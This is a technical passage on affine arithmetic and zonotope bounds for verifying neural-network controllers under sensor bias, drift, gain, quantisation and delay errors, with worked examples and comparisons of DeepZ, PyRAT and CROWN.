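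| Slow drift | previous bias $+\; d\,\delta_k$ | Old symbols kept, one added | Yes, unless the total bias also has a limit |
| Gain error | $u(1+g\gamma)$ | $\gamma$ reused, remainder new | Only if $u$ is a known number |
| Quantisation | $p_k + \tfrac{q}{2}\kappa_k$ | New | No |
| Saturation | line plus remainder | New | Only if the commands do not straddle a limit |
| Dead zone | line plus remainder | New | Only if the commands do not straddle a threshold |
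| Known delay | stored form from an earlier step | None needed | Yes, for a whole number of steps |

### Constant bias and fresh noise

ISO 5725, the international standard on measurement accuracy, splits a sensor's error into a calibration error that is the same for every reading and a random error that changes each time. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) writes this model in affine arithmetic for runtime monitoring, where software checks a machine against its specification while the machine operates.

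Suppose a position sensor has a bias of up to 0.05 metres and noise of up to 0.01 metres. Its reading at step $k$ is

$$y_k = p_k + 0.05\beta + 0.01\eta_k.$$

The symbol $\beta$ has no index because every reading contains the same bias. A controller that needs the velocity can subtract two successive readings and divide by the 0.1 seconds between them:

$$\frac{y_{k+1}-y_k}{0.1} = \frac{p_{k+1}-p_k}{0.1} + 0.1\eta_{k+1} - 0.1\eta_k.$$

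The bias cancels, so the estimate is within 0.2 metres per second of the true average velocity. If the program creates a new bias symbol at each reading instead of reusing one, the terms $0.5\beta_{k+1}-0.5\beta_k$ remain and the bound grows to 1.2 metres per second.

In logical notation, the difference is the order of two quantifiers. Finkbeiner and colleagues define a series of readings as consistent with the true values if

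$$\exists \beta\;\; \forall k\;\; \exists \eta_k:\quad y_k = p_k + 0.05\beta + 0.01\eta_k,$$

here with the example's numbers in place of their general limits. One bias must account for all the readings, while each reading has its own noise. Swapping the first two quantifiers would allow a different bias at every step, which is the model that gave 1.2.

Reusing a symbol tightens a bound only when the errors partly cancel. If a controller adds two readings, the bias contributes 0.1 metres to the bound whether or not the readings share a bias symbol. The mean of fifty readings has the same error bound as a single reading, 0.06 metres, because all fifty noise symbols could equal 1 at once.

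One symbol can also link different quantities. In the example, the latest position reading and the velocity estimate both contain $\eta_{k+1}$. Subtracting 0.1 times the velocity from the position cancels that term and leaves an error of at most 0.06 metres, whereas separate bounds would give 0.08. The same happens in the factory robot that Finkbeiner and colleagues monitor, which estimates its position from measured accelerations. After 3.1 seconds the uncertainty in its $y$-coordinate is

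$$0.0103\varepsilon_0 + 0.0043\varepsilon_1 + 0.0073\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the calibration error, which also appears in the $x$-coordinate. Perfect calibration would remove a third of the uncertainty in $y$.

New noise at each step makes the affine forms longer. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) gives each input of a digital filter its own symbol, so a filter that runs forever needs infinitely many symbols. Finkbeiner and colleagues limit the number by merging symbols, which produces a slightly larger zonotope.

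### When the bias drifts

Reusing $\beta$ is sound only if the bias is constant. Suppose the bias moves steadily from −0.05 to +0.05 metres over fifty control steps, or 0.002 metres per step. The velocity error can then reach 0.22 metres per second, which exceeds the bound of 0.2 calculated with a shared symbol. The discrepancy is much larger for readings that are far apart. If the controller calculates how far the machine has moved in five seconds, the shared symbol gives an error bound of 0.02 metres, but the true error can reach 0.12. Any proof that relied on the smaller bound would be invalid, even though every reading stayed within its specified error of 0.06 metres.

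A sound model of slow drift starts with the bias $0.05\beta$ and adds a new term $0.002\delta_k$ at each step. This model gives the correct bounds of 0.22 and 0.12 in the two calculations above. If the drift rate is unknown but constant, a single drift symbol $\delta$ is enough, and the bias at step $k$ is $0.05\beta + 0.002k\delta$.

After fifty steps, the step-by-step model allows a bias of 0.15 metres, even if the manufacturer guarantees that the bias never exceeds 0.05. An affine form cannot express that guarantee, because the guarantee limits a sum of noise symbols, while each symbol in the form varies independently between −1 and 1. Creating a new bias symbol at every step keeps the bias within 0.05 metres but brings back the velocity bound of 1.2. Both models are sound, so a program can run the analysis with each and keep the tighter bound for each quantity.

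### Gain errors

An actuator with a gain error applies a certain percentage more or less than the command. Suppose the error is at most 5% and the command is $2+0.5\varepsilon_1$. With $\varepsilon_2$ for the gain, the actuator applies

$$(2+0.5\varepsilon_1)(1+0.05\varepsilon_2) = 2+0.5\varepsilon_1+0.1\varepsilon_2+0.025\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2.$$

The last term is a product of two noise symbols, so affine arithmetic covers it with a remainder term:

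$$2+0.5\varepsilon_1+0.1\varepsilon_2+0.025\varepsilon_3.$$

The computed range is $[1.375, 2.625]$, only 4% wider than the true range of $[1.425, 2.625]$. If the gain stays the same, the next step reuses $\varepsilon_2$ but needs a new remainder symbol. If the controller issues the same command twice, the actuator applies the same value both times, and the affine forms show that the two values differ by at most 0.05.

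When the command is a known number, no remainder is necessary, since $2(1+0.05\varepsilon_2)$ is $2+0.1\varepsilon_2$. Runtime monitoring benefits from this because the software already has the sensor reading when it multiplies it by the error. Finkbeiner and colleagues, for example, monitor a car's carbon monoxide emissions this way, with errors of 1% to 20%. A proof made before the machine runs has to cover every possible reading, so both factors are uncertain.

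It also matters whether the specification states the error as a percentage of the true value or of the reading. If a sensor can read up to 5% below the true value, a reading of 100 can come from a true value as high as $100/0.95$, or about 105.3. A monitor that uses the model $100(1+0.05\varepsilon)$ would stop at 105 and miss some possible values. That model is correct only if the error is a percentage of the reading.

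### Quantisation, limits and dead zones

Quantisation rounds a reading to the nearest step on the sensor's scale. For a sensor that reports whole centimetres, the rounding error is at most 0.005 metres, and the model is $p_k+0.005\kappa_k$. The true position completely determines the rounding error, but $\kappa_k$ is a separate unknown in the model, so it is a remainder term. As a result, when the machine stands still, the affine bound on the estimated velocity is ±0.1 metres per second, even though successive readings are identical and the estimate is zero. However, if the position is certain to lie between 1.001 and 1.003 metres, the sensor must report 1.00, and the program can use that number without a noise symbol.

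Saturation occurs when a command exceeds what the actuator can deliver. Suppose the command is $2+0.5\varepsilon_1$, with a range of $[1.5,2.5]$, and the actuator stops at 2.2. The minimax line for this bent function gives

$$1.955+0.35\varepsilon_1+0.105\varepsilon_2,$$

whose range is $[1.5,2.41]$. Part of that range is physically impossible. Carrying an ordinary interval alongside the affine form, as Rump and Kashiwagi do, restores the limit of 2.2. If every possible command were below 2.2, saturation would have no effect and need no remainder. If every command were above it, the output would be exactly 2.2.

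Saturation can also become part of the neural network. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) appends two ReLU layers to the controller. For a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$, they compute

$$\mathrm{sat}(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b-a-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-u)\big)+a.$$

The inner ReLU enforces the upper limit, and the outer ReLU enforces the lower limit. This identity is exact. The extra layers add no looseness in that study because hybrid zonotopes, which include binary variables, represent ReLU exactly. Affine arithmetic still needs a remainder whenever the input to either ReLU could be either positive or negative.

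An engineer also has to decide whether to add the actuator error before or after applying the force limit. In *System-level Safety Guard*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) add a bounded disturbance to the command and then clip the result, so the force never exceeds the actuator's maximum. This order suits an electrical disturbance in the command signal. If the actuator's maximum force is uncertain, the error belongs after the limit, and the range of forces can extend past the nominal maximum.

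A dead zone is a range of small commands that have no effect, for example because of friction. If the actuator ignores commands up to 0.05 in size and subtracts 0.05 from the size of larger ones, the simplest sound model is $u+0.05\varepsilon$. For commands between −0.1 and 0.1, this model gives an output range of ±0.15, although the true range is ±0.05. The minimax line, which minimizes the largest error over the interval, has a slope of one third and a remainder of about 0.017, and it gives the true range.

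### Delay

A reading that arrives two steps late needs no new symbol. The program stores the affine form of the earlier position and gives it to the controller in place of the current one. Since the old and new positions share most of their symbols, the analysis keeps the relationship between them. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses a similar construction for general reachable sets, stacking the current state and the relevant past states into one vector.

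An unknown delay is harder, because its effect depends on the speed. Suppose the follower's speed is $30.1+0.1\varepsilon_1$ metres per second and its position reading is between 0 and 0.1 seconds old, or $0.05+0.05\varepsilon_2$. At constant speed, the car has travelled

$$(30.1+0.1\varepsilon_1)(0.05+0.05\varepsilon_2) \;\to\; 1.505+0.005\varepsilon_1+1.505\varepsilon_2+0.005\varepsilon_3$$

metres since the sensor took the reading. This can be as much as 3.02 metres, fifty times the combined bias and noise of the position sensor above. The program can reuse $\varepsilon_2$ if the delay is unknown but constant, and needs a new symbol at each step if it varies. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) takes a different approach and seeks safety certificates that hold whatever the delay is.

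### Where the bounds come from

Some coefficients come from data sheets. The survey *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites a data sheet that specifies a gain drift of at most 5% per year for electrochemical sensors. A proof that uses this figure also needs the calibration date, because the permitted error could be 10% two years after calibration.

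Other bounds come from recorded data. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) estimates a wheeled robot's acceleration error by inspecting such data. Most of the velocity error arises because the wheel sensors and the inertial sensor take readings at different times, a mismatch that would not be listed on either sensor's data sheet. Where the calculation needs a standard deviation, it uses half the bound. If the errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, about one in 22 would fall outside the bound.

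For normally distributed noise, a cut-off at three standard deviations leaves the risk mentioned earlier, nearly 13% per run of fifty readings. Reducing that risk to one in a million requires a cut-off of about 5.6 standard deviations, which nearly doubles every noise coefficient. This calculation assumes that the normal distribution is accurate far into its tails, where engineers have the least data.

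Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that assumed noise bounds are rarely easy to justify in advance. They calibrate the bounds with measurements from a test bench for car brakes. The method enlarges the model's error sets until the model covers every recorded run, while keeping the predicted ranges as small as possible. When a supplier changes a component, the engineers first widen the error sets as a precaution and then recalibrate them with new measurements.

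A finite set of recordings cannot prove that the bounds will hold in every future run, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges, but it can support a statistical guarantee. In a pendulum example, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) shows that 500 recorded runs are enough to conclude, with confidence above 99.9999%, that the model will cover a new run with a probability of at least 95%. Coverage of 98% requires about 1,160 runs, and by the same formula 99.99% would require about 234,000. The guarantee applies only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the recordings, so a guarantee from summer tests would not extend to winter.

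The choice of test matters as much as the number of runs. Reachset conformance, the weakest of the three criteria in that paper, requires each measured value to lie in the range predicted for its time step. The drifting sensor would pass, because every reading is within 0.06 metres of the true position. Trace conformance requires one set of errors that reproduces the whole run. The drifting sensor would fail this test, because no single bias explains an error of −0.05 at the start and +0.05 at the end when the noise is at most 0.01. An engineer who wants to reuse a bias symbol should therefore test whole runs.

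### Mismatch inside an analog network

Errors can also arise inside the controller. In 2025, Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, studied neural networks built as analog circuits, which represent numbers by electric currents and use very little power. Transistors of the same design differ slightly when manufactured, so each neuron's output is a little too large or too small. Circuit simulations showed that the error grows in proportion to the output, which makes it a gain error:

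$$\tilde h = h\,(1+\alpha\varepsilon).$$

Here $h$ is the intended output, and every neuron has its own noise symbol. The first layer has a larger coefficient $\alpha$ than the later layers because its circuit contains more transistors. The team obtained the coefficients from 75 seconds of simulations of two connected neurons and could reuse them for any network built from the same parts. They chose the coefficients to cover either one or three standard deviations of the simulated variation.

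The tests used two small classifiers, one that identifies iris flowers from four measurements and one that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The table compares full circuit simulations on a server with zonotope calculations on a home computer, and gives the share of simulated outputs that the zonotopes enclosed.

| Classifier | Simulation time | Zonotope time | Enclosed, one sigma | Enclosed, three sigma |
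|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 7,935 s | 0.265 s | 88.66% | 99.99% |
| MNIST | 162,815 s | 0.763 s | 93.71% | 99.99% |

The zonotopes enclosed 89% to 94% of the outputs, although one standard deviation covers only about 68% of a single neuron's variation, because they cover the case where all the neurons err in the worst direction at once. In most simulations the errors partly cancelled. If the errors are independent and normal, all 11 neurons with mismatch in the iris network stay within one standard deviation in only about 1.5% of chips. They all stay within three in about 97%, so a proof at three sigma would leave out about 3% of chips, although many of those would still work correctly.

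Of the 75 iris flowers in the test set, the network classified 69 correctly without mismatch. Zonotope analysis proved that 59 of these classifications would remain correct despite mismatch, and a second method proved this for 63. The second method splits the affine forms at each ReLU and stores the pieces in a decision diagram.

To simplify the calculation, the zonotope method replaces $h\alpha\varepsilon$ with a new symbol multiplied by the term's largest possible magnitude. For the 5% gain error above, this gives $2+0.5\varepsilon_1+0.125\varepsilon_4$. The range is the same as before, but the gain no longer has its own symbol. This makes no difference for a classifier that runs once, but a controller uses the same chip, with the same mismatch, at every step, so the shortcut loses information. For two identical commands, it allows the applied values to differ by up to 0.25, five times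 the bound obtained by reusing the gain symbol.

### State-estimation error and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Many controllers act on a state estimate that other software computes from sensor readings. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify such systems without affine forms. They write the estimate as $x+e$, where $x$ is the true state and each component of the error $e$ has a bound. Their method works backwards from the failure states to find every starting state from which some sequence of errors causes a failure.

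Let $l(x)$ be a safety margin that is zero or negative in the failure states, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin that the worst errors can force between time $t$ and the final time $T$, starting from $x$. It satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_{e}\,\nabla V\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x+e)\big),\;\; l(x)-V\Big\}=0, \qquad V(x,T)=l(x),$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state and $\pi$ is the controller. The inner minimum picks the error that drives the system towards danger fastest. A computer solves the equation on a grid of states, and a starting state is safe if its value is positive. When $\pi$ is a neural network, finding the worst error exactly may be too difficult. A network verifier then bounds the commands that the network could issue at each grid point, and the equation uses the worst of those. This is sound but may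 be pessimistic.

The first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turned these into steering commands. Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from simulated images. They proved the aircraft safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% coverage, the original controller was unsafe, but some other settings of its two parameters were still safe.

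Even the 99.68% bound excludes about one image in 300. A run uses 200 images, taken at ten per second, so if the errors are independent, almost half of runs would include at least one image whose error exceeds the bound. The proof does not cover those runs, although a single bad estimate would rarely push the aircraft off the runway.

In the second test, a lunar rover navigated in the dark by comparing successive camera images. The bound on its position error grew by 0.1 metres per second along each axis, and turning on the headlights reset the error to zero. Bounding the network's commands took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving the equation took 20 seconds. The results showed how long the rover could safely drive before it needed its lights. The team also simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state with a conventional controller and random errors. These simulations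 missed many unsafe states that solving the equation revealed.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a set-based verification tool, on a simplified rover with one obstacle. The set of starting states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Part of this gap arose because NNV was configured to put an axis-aligned box around its set after every step, which discarded the shared unknowns. Without the boxes, the ratio at one second fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but the calculation became too large for longer horizons. The grid solution is an approximation, so a strict proof would also need a bound on its numerical error.

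The grid limits this method to systems with few state variables. With 100 points per axis, three variables need a million grid points, and the two cars, with a position, speed and acceleration each, would need a trillion. The method also lets the estimation error change freely between steps, which corresponds to a new noise symbol at every step. To model a constant bias, the engineer would have to add it as another state variable, making the grid 100 times larger, whereas affine arithmetic needs one noise symbol for the same bias.

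## Carrying the bounds through a neural network

Affine arithmetic carries the affine forms of the sensor errors through the network to produce an affine form for its command. It computes each layer's weighted sums exactly and adds at most one remainder term for each activation function. In this section, $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds of a neuron's weighted sum $z$, so $u$ no longer stands for the command.

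### Weights and biases

If the inputs to a layer form the zonotope $c+G\varepsilon$, and the layer has the weight matrix $W$ and the constants (biases) $b$, its weighted sums are

$$W(c+G\varepsilon)+b = (Wc+b) + (WG)\,\varepsilon.$$

The weights multiply the centre and every generator, and the biases shift only the centre. This step needs no new noise symbols, except any for rounding errors.

The small network that Clavière and colleagues compute by hand shows how this works. Its first hidden neuron has weights −1 and 4 and bias 5, and its second has weights 3 and −8 and bias 6. Suppose the inputs 1 and 2 are sensor readings with errors of up to 0.1, written as $1+0.1\varepsilon_1$ and $2+0.1\varepsilon_2$. The weighted sums are

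$$z_1 = 12 - 0.1\varepsilon_1 + 0.4\varepsilon_2, \qquad z_2 = -7 + 0.3\varepsilon_1 - 0.8\varepsilon_2.$$

The first ReLU input lies between 11.5 and 12.5, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second lies between −8.1 and −5.9, so ReLU replaces it with zero. The output layer multiplies the first result by −0.5 and adds 2, which gives $-4+0.05\varepsilon_1-0.2\varepsilon_2$. The output's exact range is therefore −4.25 to −3.75, and the second sensor has exactly four times as much influence on the output as the first.

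### ReLU

A ReLU neuron is stable if its weighted sum, which lies in $[l,u]$, cannot change sign. If $l\ge 0$, the affine form passes through unchanged, and if $u\le 0$, the output is exactly zero. An unstable neuron, with $l<0<u$, needs a linear approximation.

Suppose the approximation has slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Two parallel lines with this slope must enclose the ReLU curve from $l$ to $u$. The lower line is $\lambda z$, which touches the curve at its kink. The upper line must lie above both ends of the curve, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, so its height above the lower line must be at least

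$$\max\{-\lambda l,\; (1-\lambda)u\}.$$

The first expression grows with $\lambda$ and the second shrinks, so the smallest height occurs where they are equal, at $\lambda=u/(u-l)$. The height is then $-ul/(u-l)$. Placing the centre line halfway between the two lines gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\to\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,z + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

The offset and the remainder coefficient are both $\mu$. Singh, Gehr and colleagues reached the same formula in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) by minimizing the area of the parallelogram that the two lines form. Their verifier, DeepZ, applies it to each neuron separately.

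In the small network, the second neuron becomes unstable if the error of the second sensor grows from 0.1 to 1. Its weighted sum is then $-7+0.3\varepsilon_1-8\varepsilon_2$, with $l=-15.3$ and $u=1.3$. The slope is 0.078 and $\mu$ is 0.599, and the network's output becomes

$$-3.95 + 0.07\varepsilon_1 - 2.63\varepsilon_2 + 0.60\varepsilon_3.$$

The computed range is $[-7.25,-0.65]$, while the true range is $[-6.05,-0.65]$. The lower bound is too low because the affine form lets the second neuron's output fall to −1.2, although ReLU never returns a negative number.

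Any feed-forward network produces a result of this kind. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, write it as

$$c + G\varepsilon + H\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ contains the symbols that entered the network and $\eta$ contains the new symbols from the activations. $G$ shows how the command depends on each sensor error, to first order, and $H$ shows how much uncertainty the linear approximations have added. The car's network has 100 neurons, so one pass adds at most 100 remainder terms. It adds fewer when the sensors are precise, because fewer neurons are then unstable.

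### Tanh and the sigmoid

Tanh and the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, are curved everywhere, so they need a remainder term whenever their input is uncertain. Trapiello and colleagues give a recipe that works for any smooth function $f$ of one variable. The slope is that of the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the curve:

$$a = \frac{f(u)-f(l)}{u-l}.$$

The program then finds the largest and smallest values of $f(z)-az$ on the interval. Their midpoint is the offset, and half their difference is the remainder coefficient. These values occur at the ends of the interval or where the curve has slope $a$. For tanh, the points with slope $a$ satisfy $\tanh z=\pm\sqrt{1-a}$. For the sigmoid, *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for training robust networks, finds them by solving the quadratic equation $aY^2+(2a-1)Y+a=0$ for $Y=e^{-z}$.

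For S-shaped functions, DeepZ uses the minimum-range line, whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at $l$ and $u$. The table compares it with the chord and the minimax line for tanh on $[-1,1]$, where all three have an offset of zero.

| Line for tanh on [−1, 1] | Slope | Remainder coefficient | Range of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-range | 0.420 | 0.342 | ±0.762 |
| Chord | 0.762 | 0.082 | ±0.843 |
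| Minimax | 0.816 | 0.055 | ±0.871 |

For tanh and the sigmoid, DeepZ's line minimizes the remainder only among lines that keep the output range exact, a condition Trapiello and colleagues omit. Here its remainder is four times as large as the chord's. A program that also tracks an ordinary interval can use the chord and still limit the output to ±0.762.

Enclosures for the sigmoid follow from those for tanh, because $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$. On $[-2,2]$, the chord gives

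$$\sigma(z) \;\to\; 0.5 + 0.190z + 0.041\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) also uses the chord for the sigmoid, but its printed formula halves the remainder twice, so the resulting enclosure leaves out part of the curve.

### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Affine arithmetic can give tighter or looser bounds than interval arithmetic, even for networks with only two hidden neurons. Take a single input $x=\varepsilon_1$, which lies between −1 and 1, and let the hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the slope is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.25, so the hidden outputs are

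$$\hat h_1 = 0.25+0.5\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2, \qquad \hat h_2 = 0.25-0.5\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_3.$$

If the first network adds the outputs of its two neurons, the result is $|x|$, whose true range is $[0,1]$. In affine arithmetic, the $\varepsilon_1$ terms cancel and leave $0.5+0.25\varepsilon_2+0.25\varepsilon_3$, which gives exactly $[0,1]$. Interval arithmetic adds $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ and gets $[0,2]$, because it treats the two neurons as independent, although they are never active together.

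The second network subtracts them, so its output is $x$, with a true range of $[-1,1]$. Interval arithmetic computes $[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1]$, which is exact. Affine arithmetic gives $\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2-0.25\varepsilon_3$, with a range of $[-1.5,1.5]$.

The affine result is too wide because affine arithmetic treats the two remainder symbols as unrelated, although they stand for the same error. For every $x$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ both equal $2|x|-1$, so the last two terms cancel.

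The second network also occurs in practice. Some image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several numbers, and an earlier tool, DNNV, converted these into ReLUs with the identity

$$\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-b).$$

The last two terms are the second network applied to $b$. Lemesle and colleagues replace them with $b$, which removes two possible remainder terms without changing the function. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different affine bounds.

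Since neither method always gives the tighter range, verifiers combine them, as Rump and Kashiwagi do. PyRAT, which Lemesle and colleagues develop at the French research organisation CEA, always calculates intervals too and keeps the overlap between the two ranges. This gives the exact range for both small networks. It also helps inside a larger network. The affine range of $\hat h_1$ is $[-0.5,1]$, so a second ReLU applied to it would appear unstable and add another remainder term. The interval $[0,1]$ shows that the second ReLU is stable and leaves its input unchanged.

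The overlap improves a quantity's range but does not restore lost dependence. Suppose a later calculation subtracts the input $x$ from the output of the second network. The true result is always zero. The affine forms give ±0.5, and the intervals give ±2, even though the interval for the output was exact.

### From image classifiers to current verifiers

Researchers first carried zonotopes through neural networks to study image classifiers. A classifier is robust around an image if every slightly altered version gets the same label. *AI2* (2018), by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, describes a handwritten 8 with 84 bright pixels, each of which may become brighter by any amount up to the maximum. At ordinary computer precision, this allows more than $10^{1154}$ images. A single zonotope represents them all exactly, and passing it through the network once proved that the network labels all of them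 as an 8. The paper's tests included networks with up to 53,000 neurons.

AI2 handled ReLU less efficiently than the formula above, treating the positive and negative cases separately and then joining the resulting zonotopes into one. Singh and colleagues found this slow and imprecise. DeepZ replaced this step with a single new noise symbol per unstable neuron. On a network with 88,500 neurons, DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the test images in an average of 133 seconds each, when every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

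That network had been easier to verify from the start because its training penalized the effects of such changes. On another network trained in the same way, with 34,688 neurons, DeepZ proved far fewer images robust as the input set grew, from 97% for changes of 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds because more neurons became unstable and each one added a symbol. Some of the unproven images may have been vulnerable to the larger changes, so loose bounds may not explain the whole decline.

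The same ReLU rule is still in use. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adds one generator per unstable neuron, as DeepZ does. PyRAT uses the rule too, and came second in the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers.

Controllers usually have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, but a proof may have to cover a much larger part of each input's range. For example, on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, a single zonotope pass in PyRAT proved only 4 of 186 properties, and a search for counterexamples disproved 13. When PyRAT also split the input ranges into smaller pieces, it proved 133 and disproved 45, leaving 8 undecided. Lemesle and colleagues attribute PyRAT's strength on networks with few inputs to this combination of fast zonotope analysis and well-chosen splits. On a larger image network with 2.5 million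 parameters, a single zonotope pass proved none of 100 robustness properties.

For networks that choose among several actions, it matters how the verifier checks the result. ACAS Xu gives each possible advisory a score, and a property may require one score to stay below another. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with two scores:

$$\hat y_0 = -2+3\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1, \qquad \hat y_1 = \varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1.$$

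The ranges of $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$, $[-7,3]$ and $[-3,3]$, overlap, so comparing them doesn't establish which score is larger. The difference $\hat y_0-\hat y_1=-2+2\varepsilon_0$ lies between −4 and 0, which proves that the first score never exceeds the second. PyRAT adds this subtraction to the network as an extra layer.

Rounding errors limit what these proofs establish. PyRAT rounds every operation pessimistically on a CPU, but runs faster on a GPU without this guarantee. Even careful rounding in the verifier may not cover the deployed network's rounding errors, which can differ because the network can add the same numbers in a different order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that zonotope verification is not sound in general for networks as they run in practice.

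### CROWN: separate upper and lower lines

The main alternative also replaces each activation with linear bounds, but the upper and lower bounds may have different slopes. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Its descendant, alpha-beta-CROWN, won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024.

For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the same as in affine arithmetic. The lower line is $\alpha z$, and Li and colleagues explain that any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid. Choosing a suitable $\alpha$ can reduce the area between the lines. For a weighted sum between −1 and 3, the affine parallelogram has an area of 3, while a lower line with slope 1 reduces the area to 2.

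CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound for the second small network, it starts with the output $h_1-h_2$. The first neuron has a positive weight, so CROWN replaces it with its lower line, $\alpha x$. The second has a negative weight, so CROWN replaces it with its upper line, $0.5-0.5x$. This gives

$$h_1-h_2 \;\ge\; \alpha x - (0.5-0.5x) = (\alpha+0.5)\,x - 0.5,$$

which is smallest at $x=-1$, where it equals $-1-\alpha$. By symmetry, the upper bound is $1+\alpha$. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

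The slope $\alpha$ determines how tight the result is. With $\alpha=0$, CROWN gives the exact range $[-1,1]$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the upper and lower lines are parallel and the result is $[-1.5,1.5]$, as in affine arithmetic. With $\alpha=1$, it is $[-2,2]$. For the first small network, all three slopes give the exact range $[0,1]$.

The agreement at $\alpha=0.5$ is expected. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that DeepZ and an older method, Fast-Lin, are the special case of linear bounds with equal slopes. CROWN can also choose equal slopes, so with the best slopes its bounds are never looser than those of affine arithmetic, provided both methods start from the same ranges for every neuron. A fixed rule for choosing the slopes does not guarantee this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CROWN chose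 the slope separately for each neuron and proved networks robust to changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

Choosing better lines improves the bounds only to a limited extent. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the tightest bounds that methods of this family can obtain when they approximate each activation separately. For image classifiers, these bounds were only slightly better than existing ones. The smallest harmful change that an attack could find was typically 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change proved harmless. This is one reason leading verifiers also split the problem into cases.

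### Cost and retained dependence

Which method takes less computation depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) compares the operation counts for a network with $\kappa$ layers of at most $n$ neurons. Evaluating the network once takes about $n^2\kappa$ operations. Affine arithmetic multiplies this by the number of noise symbols, $q$. CROWN takes about $n^3\kappa^2$ operations because it needs a range for every neuron before it can choose the lines, and finding each range takes a separate backward pass.

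If every neuron is unstable, $q$ grows to about $n\kappa$ and the two methods need the same order of computation. If most neurons are stable, as they may be with small sensor errors, affine arithmetic needs less computation. The comparison is less favorable to affine arithmetic when the input already has many noise symbols, because it has to carry all of them through every layer. Running times also depend on the hardware. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of input pieces at once on a graphics processor.

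Verifiers can also combine the two methods. A narrower range for a neuron makes its remainder term smaller and may prove the neuron stable, so a zonotope program benefits from ranges from a stronger verifier. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses this approach to bound the error of replacing a network's activations with polynomials. Its verified errors were about 1.2 times smaller than those of an earlier method that used zonotopes for the ranges.

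Fingerhut and colleagues avoid the choice by changing the network. They train it as the difference of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. Evaluating both subnetworks at two corners of the input box, where all inputs are at their lowest and where all are at their highest, then bounds the output. On deep networks, the bounds were tighter than those from zonotopes or CROWN, and only 5.1% wider than those from a version of CROWN that optimizes its slopes. However, the method doesn't help an engineer who has to verify an existing controller, and the interval it produces doesn't show how much each sensor error contributed.

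Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, while the states and readings in a control loop usually form a tilted zonotope. The noise symbols range over a box, so an engineer can use them as the network's inputs and add the zonotope's formula $c+G\varepsilon$ as a first linear layer. CROWN then bounds the command by two linear functions of the noise symbols.

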